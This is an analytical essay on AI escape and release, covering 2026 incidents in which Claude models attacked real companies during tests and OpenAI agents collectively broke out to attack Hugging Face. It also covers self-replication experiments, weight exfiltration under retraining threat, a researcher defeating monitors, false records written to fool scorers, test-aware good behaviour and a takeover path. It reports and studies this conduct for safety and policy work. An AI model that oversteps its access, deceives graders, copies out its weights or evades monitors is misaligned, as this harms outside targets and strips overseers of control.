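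All four incidents count as escapes of the lowest degree. The models reached the internet through a connection that the people responsible for them believed was closed, but they kept running on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic says that in the first three incidents, Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. An escape doesn't have to be intentional, but the lack of intent distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's, in which agents worked to get past a barrier. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in August, but it was not an escape because the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

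In July Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models (a harness is the software around a model). The prompt had told the models that nothing they could reach was real. In September the company withdrew that judgment. It now thinks that the models reasoned in a biased way, giving too little weight to evidence that would have required them to stop, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

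The change of mind rests partly on experiments. Researchers edited what Claude Mythos 5 had seen in its transcript so that the setting looked less like a simulation, then restarted it from chosen points. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the setting was real. Separate copies of the model, shown single results from the run without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

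The same method produced worse results for the internal research model. It had stopped on its own in the actual incident, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July, but it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic made these findings about its own products, but they go against its interest and its earlier statement. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

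### Lost control, or badly sealed tests?

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". He pointed out that no human was directing the agents, nobody had intended the attack and it did real harm. He called it "clear evidence that society currently doesn't know how to build them fully safely". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

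A competing interpretation blames the people who ran the tests. They told models to attack computers, turned off the safeguards and failed to check that the test environments were sealed off. On this view, the incidents show careless engineering and provide little evidence that AI is getting out of control. Anthropic took a similar view in July, and Moody used the title of the September essay that counted the major incidents to reject the word "rogue".

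The facts about Anthropic's tests favour the second reading on containment. Finding an open connection does not show that a model could break through a closed one, and Claude used only basic techniques against the organisations it attacked. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

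OpenAI's case is harder to explain that way. The company had isolated its agents and had repaired the system days before they got out. They used a previously unknown flaw, which no available update would have fixed. The sandbox that held Mythos Preview in April also had every available update. This shows that such a sandbox can hold a capable model, but not that it will hold the next one, or a thousand at once. OpenAI was careless in handling the warnings, but its barrier was still a serious one, and the agents overcame it without human help.

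The case also supports one premise of the older argument that confinement fails, namely that keepers cannot foresee every use of a channel. OpenAI had allowed a narrow service for a narrow purpose. The premise was originally about systems much more intelligent than their keepers. These agents were not, but they were numerous and persistent. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents that share what they learn can build on one another's failed escape attempts, which agents working independently cannot do.

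Hobbhahn's three observations are all correct, but "loss of control" fits only in the looser senses of the term. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the attack looks like a large "deviation", which is the lowest degree. The attack also does not settle whether companies can build safe agents for ordinary use, because these agents lacked protections that OpenAI's products have. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on how often a model would break into systems outside its task when it ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's coding product. The rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research setting. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and was testing for a problem it already knew about.

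The two readings mostly explain different things. Poor sealing of the test environments explains how Claude reached real companies, and partly explains how OpenAI's agents did. It doesn't explain why a model kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real, or why hundreds of agents joined a break-in they knew was outside their task.

### What better isolation would have changed

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models would have attacked only fictional machines, as the exercise required.

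Anthropic also suggested in July that a clearer prompt, stating which systems were in bounds, would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The Hugging Face attack gives reason to doubt this, because OpenAI had specified in its instructions which approach was allowed, and agents discussed the restriction at length while working to get round it. A clear instruction may be enough for a model that has misunderstood its situation, as Opus 4.7 partly had, but it does little to stop a model that understands the rule and has a strong incentive to break it.

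An effective block on the agents' internet access would have protected Hugging Face, but would not by itself have protected OpenAI, whose research systems the agents could reach from inside. OpenAI would also have had to isolate the agents from one another and from the services they shared. It has since begun adding separate layers of network control, intended to hold even if one machine or a whole cluster is compromised.

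Monitoring might have made up for weak isolation. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to watch its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly. But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and in June the person on call let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Anthropic found that monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but that a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, the one that worries the company most.

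Isolation would not have changed how the models behaved once they had a chance to do harm. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do in reality. But in the original scenario, Mythos 5 had also said that its setting was simulated when it was real.

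Isolation also has drawbacks. OpenAI said in July that its new controls would slow its research. Isolated tests are also less realistic. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and its pre-release checks did not show how Mythos 5 would behave in one. A perfectly sealed test protects everyone outside it while it runs, but it may reveal little about what the model will do when a customer gives it internet access.

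## What an escaped AI would still need

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran programs on dozens of outside servers, but OpenAI could stop them by ending its test runs, because the models never left its machines. The case illustrates a common objection to worries about escape, which is that getting out achieves little by itself. An escaped AI may have no computers to run on and no way to pay for them, and its developer will be trying to switch it off.

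*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from METR (then called ARC Evals), describes what an AI would need to keep going on its own. It defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights on new systems, and improve itself. The definition leaves out stealing the weights, because a leak or a human thief could supply them. An AI that escaped unaided would also have to obtain its weights and survive attempts to shut it down.

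How hard these requirements are to meet depends on where the AI runs:

| Requirement | Running on its own elsewhere | Running unsupervised inside its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It must get a copy out | Already at hand |
| Hardware | It must find machines with enough specialised chips | Already at hand, in large numbers |
| Money or access | It must pay a hosting company or use stolen access | The developer pays |
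| Surviving a shutdown | Many separate owners would have to find and delete every copy | One company can end everything, once it knows |

The objection is strongest for an AI running outside its developer, because that AI must meet all four requirements. An AI running inside the developer meets the first three from the start.

### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether AI systems try to do this from whether they can. On whether they try, the paper cites two experiments from 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled evaluation, it copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in a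 comparison condition. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. These experiments tested willingness under particular prompting and provide little evidence about whether a copy could survive.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) made an early claim of success in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself to a second machine in 70% of attempts. The researchers had given it direct access to that machine, so it did not have to obtain any computing power.

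The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025 to test separately the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its 20 evaluations cover four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run, and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to get a copy running and keep it running. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

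An AI's chance of completing a series of stages can be much lower than its average success rate per stage. If it must complete four stages in a row and succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four only about 13% of the time. If its success rates are 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is still 60%, but it completes all four about 6% of the time. An AI that can retry a failed stage would do better than this, and one that gives itself away by failing would do worse.

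In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole task by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered a request. Outside researchers do not have the weights of Claude or GPT models, so those models had to copy Qwen's weights instead of their own.

| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy | Runs in which it refused |
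|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 19% |

Models improved mostly at the later steps, where AISI had found them weakest. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in every attempt but rarely got a copy working there. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 usually did both. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what current ones can do.

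In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next without human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The task was easier than it would be for an escaped AI because each target had suitable chips, one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. Air and colleagues think that finding exposed servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned in the same article that it may soon be impossible for anyone to shut down a rogue AI that has copied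 itself to thousands of computers.

The experiment supports O'Reilly's view of the present danger. It shows that leading models can carry out the whole sequence against easy targets, but not that one could obtain its own weights from a guarded company and then find somewhere to run them. The evidence is stronger for Ladish's warning, which concerns the trend. Yet Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

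### What it costs to run one copy

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The file is about 119 gigabytes, and the model runs on two H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues put the price of renting the pair at $5–8 an hour, which comes to about $3,700–5,800 for a month of continuous use.

The most capable models are probably much larger, but their developers do not publish the sizes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored just as compactly, would take up nearly 1,000 gigabytes. Holding them would take at least thirteen H100s, and sixteen would leave some memory for running the model. At the same rental price, sixteen chips would cost $40–64 an hour, or roughly $29,000–47,000 a month. The true cost could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model's size, the chips and how fast the copy has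 to run.

A business with a few employees could afford that, so one copy would not stand out by its cost among the customers of a large hosting company. One copy could also run many agents at once, because they can all use the same set of weights. The estimate suggests that running one copy is not the difficulty, although Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate because of the resources it would need. Watkins is more convincing about the copying itself, since moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably create a great deal of suspicious traffic.

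Growth would be much harder. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 chips and cost $29–47 million a month. An AI that paid for these chips would need the income of a substantial company. An AI that stole access would have to take over expensive machines from many owners, who would have reason to ask why their work had slowed. Each new copy would also give investigators another chance to find the operation and learn what to look for.

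Speed could partly make up for this. In Palisade's tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. The number of copies grows if each one sets up more than one successor on average before somebody removes it, and shrinks towards zero if the average is below one, however fast the copying is. Nobody has measured how many successors each copy would set up against real targets.

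Smaller models are cheaper to run. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single older chip at $1–2 an hour, roughly $700–1,500 a month, and it did better in the tests than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The cost of a given level of ability is therefore falling. But an AI limited to a small model would be less capable than the people and systems looking for it, because they would have the largest models.

Even a large population of copies would depend on people to make chips, repair machines and supply electricity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, an escaped AI could still do great damage, but it would not survive destroying the society that keeps it running.

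### Running unsupervised inside the developer

An AI inside its developer doesn't have to solve most of these problems. The sixteen chips in the example would be less than 0.02% of the chips in a data centre with 100,000. The company keeps the hardware working, pays for the electricity and adds new chips as they come out. The AI also works close to the training of later models and the software that monitors them, which matter most for its future. Redwood Research gave similar reasons for ranking the internal case above the external one.

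The danger also begins earlier, because companies use their models internally before release. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview emerged only during monitored internal use. Anthropic now reviews a model for 24 hours before staff can use it widely as an agent, but acknowledges that this is too short to test the long-running tasks that concern it most.

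However, the developer owns every machine involved, keeps records of what happens on them and can turn them off without anyone's permission. An internal rogue deployment would therefore be easier to end than an external one if somebody noticed it, although it would also be easier to start.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined this case at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them. METR also used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and records of past misbehaviour, including 44 incidents in which, according to The Decoder, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

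METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

METR considered a small deployment plausible partly because agents could already complete software projects that would take an expert weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The motive in these cases was therefore to succeed at a task, which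 might be enough to start unauthorised activity but gives an agent little reason to continue it once the task is over.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but planned the attempts in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read those notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models have to do their hard thinking in written text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That conclusion would no longer hold if a developer built a model that could plan at length without writing anything down.

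METR was more confident in the limits it set on the risk than it had been in earlier projects. It says it could drop the caveats from those projects because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. The finding about small deployments is still a judgment, qualified by "plausibly", since nobody observed an agent start one. The reassuring conclusions depend on the company actively investigating or making shutdown a high priority. Two months later, OpenAI was doing neither for days at a time, although it had received alerts.

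The July incident also showed that stopping a group of AI agents may not end the unauthorised access they gained. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents that later took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure got in with keys that the Hugging Face attackers had left in shared storage.

### How close the July attack came to a takeover

Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave a personal assessment on Planned Obsolescence in August. Cotra wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the known cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents had edited a test or opened an answer file.

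The figure reflects Cotra's comparison of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how much they deceived. It is not a probability or a date. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents meant these records to fool an automatic scorer, and the examples found were small trials, but the same techniques would have affected records that people read.

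In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside the AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They bring in newer models as the company builds them. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control its operations and the development of future AI. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI systems, which would let the agents seize power by force. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by early 2027, but she did not predict that the rest would follow on that schedule.

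An AI on this path never has to find its own chips or income, which answers much of the objection that escape is not enough. It would still need a motive, and the July evidence on that is mixed. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. An agent intent on its own survival would not do that, though a group pursuing a shared aim might gain from it. Their shared aim was a better test score, but Cotra's path needs agents whose aims last well beyond any test. "More than 50%" is therefore an informed impression of how far behaviour had moved, with no agreed scale. It is also not independent support for METR's report, because 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk as the leaders of that study, and both went on to investigate the attack.

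In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects this view of the incident. He describes an agent as a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He argues that thousands of unsupervised steps will drift from what anyone intended, so he blames the companies that run the agents. He also distrusts the agents' written reasoning as evidence of plotting, because models sometimes give plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer and may echo the science fiction in their training data.

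Newport first explained the "swarm" as ordinary programs handing out parts of a task, then added a correction on 1 September, after details from METR implied many hundreds of independent runs. A reader commenting on the essay gave better support for a mundane explanation by quoting OpenAI's description of the main model as trained to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". Such training makes the cooperation less mysterious, but also more likely to happen again, because companies want products with those traits.

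The warning about written reasoning weakens any claim about what the agents wanted, but not the record of what they did. They coordinated their work over several days towards a few technical goals, which does not look like aimless drift. Newport's remedy would still help with Cotra's problem. He wants companies to stop running such agents unsupervised, and regulators to hold companies strictly liable for the damage. If a company followed this advice, an unauthorised deployment would have far less activity to hide among, but the company would also lose much of the work it built the agents to do.

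## Voluntary release and the reasons for it

Voluntary release means that people who have authority over an AI, or possess it, choose to let it act freely. An escaped AI has to find computers, pay for them and avoid the people trying to switch it off. A released AI may face none of these problems, because its owners supply the computers and want it to keep running.

People can release an AI without thinking of it that way. A manager who gives an agent the company's passwords and tells it to deal with the suppliers has let it act freely in that part of the business, but probably thinks of this as installing software. What people do with the AI determines how much freedom it gains and whether anyone can take that freedom back.

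### Degrees of release and which ones people can undo

| What people do | What the AI can then do | How people can undo it | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an agent tools and internet access | Act on outside computers and write to people | The operator ends the session or withdraws the permissions | Messages sent, files changed, payments made |
| Sell access to the public | The same for many customers at once, in settings the developer never sees | The developer stops serving the model | Whatever the model has already done for each customer |
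| Put it in charge of an operation | Make decisions without waiting for approval | The owner hands the work back to staff, if anyone still knows how to do it | Decisions already carried out |
| Publish its weights | Run on anyone's computers, with whatever changes they make | Nobody can, in practice | The existence of every downloaded copy |

These can't be ranked in a single order of danger, because a small model with published weights may be less dangerous than a hosted one that runs a power grid.

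A company can stop a hosted service quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company suspended two of its newest models for every user in June 2026, after a US government order that took effect immediately.

Taking back control of an operation from an AI gets harder with time. Suppose a port hands its container scheduling to an AI. In the first year the human schedulers are still on the staff, and switching back would cost $100,000. Ten years later they have left, and switching the AI off would close the port for a week at a cost of $50 million. If a hostile AI could do $1 billion of damage, a manager who weighs the expected costs would switch it off in the first year if the chance that it was hostile seemed just over 0.01%. By the tenth year that chance would have to seem higher than 5%, even if the AI had done nothing to protect itself.

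Publishing weights is the only form of release that is irreversible from the start. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. A developer can delete its own copy and publish a safer successor, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

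### Profit and competition

People have long automated whatever work they could, to save money and because machines often do it better. Sotala expects the same to happen to management. An AI in charge of a company could take in more information than human managers, decide faster and avoid office politics. Once some firms prosper this way, their rivals have to follow or lose business. This pressure begins while AI systems are still narrow (good at only a few kinds of task) and grows as they become more general, so there may be no obvious moment when a company decides to release something dangerous.

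The risk of an expensive malfunction holds companies back. Sotala expects it to restrain large, established companies most, which gives startups a chance to overtake them by accepting the risk. Even large losses don't always deter an industry. In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million, yet financial firms kept trusting algorithms with enormous sums. Knight was risking its own money, and a firm has less reason to be careful when other people would bear the losses.

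Armed forces compete on speed. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whom Sotala cites, noted in 2012 that the US military eventually wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a weapon can't fire without their order, to "on the loop", where they only watch and intervene if something goes wrong. Human Rights Watch reported that year that the operators of some systems for shooting down missiles and rockets had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision. Those systems follow preprogrammed steps, so they are not autonomous in the sense that matters here. But they show why a commander might give up a veto, since waiting for an operator to decide could mean firing too late to stop a rocket.

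Today the commercial pressure is easiest to see in the market for AI agents, which customers buy because the agents can act. Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, one of the two models it suspended in June, to four of its own products the day after the government lifted its order. It promised to restore the model on three outside cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

Competition also leads companies to publish weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because its computers could not keep up with demand. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that this can make business sense because other organisations can run the model on their own machines, so it spreads far beyond Moonshot's capacity and competes better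 with closed American systems. Dean W. Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned that if open-weight models came to dominate, the result could be "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question too.

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag behind the best closed models in existence could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores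 earlier with models they kept private.

A closed developer that withholds a dangerous ability can therefore expect to keep it from becoming widely available only for months, unless the developers of open-weight models also hold back. They have some reason to, because a company that publishes a model's weights gives up the exclusive right to sell the model's services.

### Crime and terrorism

Some people might release an AI because they want it to do harm. Most criminals would not, since they would need the AI to follow orders to make money from it, and an AI acting freely might attract attention or turn on its owner. That leaves people who want indiscriminate destruction. They are rare, but if a great many people can obtain a capable model, a few of them may want to release it for this reason. For example, if ten million people could run one and one in a million of them wanted to release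 it, ten people would be able to do so.

Open-weight models offer such people the clearest opportunity today. A developer can monitor a closed model for misuse and close a customer's account, but it cannot control what people do with weights they have downloaded. Closed models are not completely secure either. Anthropic acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around its safeguards. The main limit on a lone attacker is that companies and governments have far more computing power and, for now, better models.

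### Moral objections to confinement

A person might also release an AI because keeping it confined seems wrong. If an AI could be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, then confining it indefinitely for something it might do would resemble imprisoning a person who has committed no crime. The philosopher David Gunkel raised the question of moral rights for machines in 2012, and Sotala cites his work as a sign that not everyone will accept confinement. Sotala adds that a designer might come to see an AI as like a child and think it deserved to act for itself, even knowing that it could not suffer.

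The closest current parallel to voluntary release is users' attachment to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users who had grown fond of it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Wanting a model to stay available is much less than wanting it to act freely, but these users' feelings did change OpenAI's decision about which AI to keep running.

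Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes the opposite view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. Marcus (2026) reproduces the English text in *Report from the Vatican*. In it, the Pope says that "machines are tools, not persons" and that they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He warns that giving them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who are harmed to confront "a faceless entity". He also wants decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to remain under effective human oversight, which would rule out some of the military uses that Sotala describes.

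No agreed test could settle whether an AI has experiences, so someone who takes Gunkel's question seriously need not accept the pope's answer. But the pope's warning about responsibility does not depend on that answer. Even if an AI could suffer, making it a legal person might let the company that built it avoid paying for damage the AI caused.

Even if an AI has moral standing, the moral case for releasing it also depends on the AI being unlikely to hurt anyone. Doctors quarantine people who have done nothing wrong when letting them go would endanger others. Someone who believed that an AI could suffer might likewise keep it confined and try to improve its treatment there.

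### Confidence that the AI is safe

Most people who release an AI presumably believe it is safe, either because it seems too weak to do serious damage or because it seems to have good values. This belief can lead even cautious people to release an AI, since they don't think they are taking a risk.

Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 is a recent example. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it trusted the added safeguards, which include smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Those safeguards mainly address what customers might ask for, so their strength is not evidence about what the model would do on its own initiative.

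People can underestimate an AI because tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out. Customers then connect the model to new tools or run many copies together, and the combination may do things that no tester tried. The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face is one example. Anthropic was overconfident in its early internal use of Mythos Preview, and so was the UK AI Security Institute when it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Judging what a model can do is hardest for a developer that publishes weights, because the judgment has to remain correct for as long as anyone keeps a copy and works on improving it.

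Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence of good values, partly because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs. Its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without an incident. At that rate, a model that customers used a million times a day would cause 3,000 incidents a day. Testers would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one event as rare as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which happened in about one run in 23,500.

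More test runs help only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has bad values. If a model with bad values would fail their tests half the time, and one with good values would always pass, then a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. But if a model with bad values would also always pass, because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, the chance stays at 10% however many times the model passes.

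Outside testing gives some protection against overconfidence, since outsiders have less reason to want a model to pass. In June Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. Government testers can catch a developer's mistakes about what a model can do, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would mislead them as easily as it would mislead the developer.

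### Desperation

The economist James Miller argued in 2012 that a person close to death might free even a dangerous AI, and Sotala adopted the argument. Doing so would be rational for anyone who cared mainly about their own survival and preferred a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of surviving an illness. Freeing an AI would raise this to 10%, because the AI might find a cure in time. It would also create a 30% chance of a catastrophe that killed ten million people. The 10% already includes the risk that the catastrophe would kill the patient, so a patient who cares only about surviving would free the AI.

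Almost any concern for other people would reverse the decision. The patient would be trading three million expected deaths for an improvement of eight percentage points in their own chances, which makes sense only if they value a stranger's life at less than one 37-millionth of their own. If they think the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, however, the expected toll falls to ten deaths and the threshold rises to 1/125. Many more people might accept that trade. Desperate people are therefore most dangerous when they are also confident that the AI is probably safe.

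A government losing a war could reach the same decision while trying to protect its citizens. Suppose defeat would kill two million of them, and releasing an AI would cut the chance of defeat from 90% to 40%, saving a million lives on average. If the AI might also cause a catastrophe that killed ten million people worldwide, a government that counted every life equally should refuse to release it once the chance of catastrophe rose above 10%. But if a tenth of the dead would be its own citizens, a government that counted only them would expect release to save more lives than it took at any chance of catastrophe below 100%.

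The closest everyday parallel is a terminally ill person who takes an experimental drug, but a failed drug harms only the patient. Few dying people have an AI that is both confined and powerful enough to save them, although anyone who can rent the computers can run a capable open-weight model. A patient can also ask a hosted AI for help without freeing it. Release makes sense only if confinement keeps the AI from helping. That is more likely in war, where waiting for human approval slows the AI down. A state may also have its own models and computers and be able to act in secret.

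### What holds release back

Liability restrains companies by making them pay for damage to other people. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year on staff who check an AI's decisions. Without these checks, there would be a 1% chance each year of a failure that cost the company $100 million and outsiders $400 million. If the company bears only its own losses, dropping the checks saves $3 million a year and adds an average of $1 million a year in losses. If it must also compensate the outsiders, the average loss rises to $5 million a year, so keeping the checks costs less.

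But a startup with assets of $50 million cannot lose more than that, so its average cost is at most $500,000 under any liability law. Liability is therefore weakest against the kind of company Sotala thought most likely to take the risk, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed ten million people. Regulators could instead limit in advance what companies let an AI run. Sotala wrote in a comment on LessWrong that this might work if many corporations began using early AGI systems in their daily business, but expected it to depend on getting many details right.

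Developers sometimes withhold a model from the public. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company began adding about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

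In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released leading closed models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction, noting that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

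On 9 June, about nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. The April restriction limited the model's release but did not confine it, since dozens of organisations were using it on their own software. The restriction was intended more to prevent misuse by people than to guard against anything the model might do unprompted.

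On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. It did so after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same flaws. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to officials' concerns. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

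The episode shows that a government can reverse a public release almost at once when a single company hosts the model. It is much less clear whether governments will use that power wisely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and said that concern for safety was hard to distinguish from hostility to Anthropic. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned the decision's legal basis, because in 2025 the government had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports.

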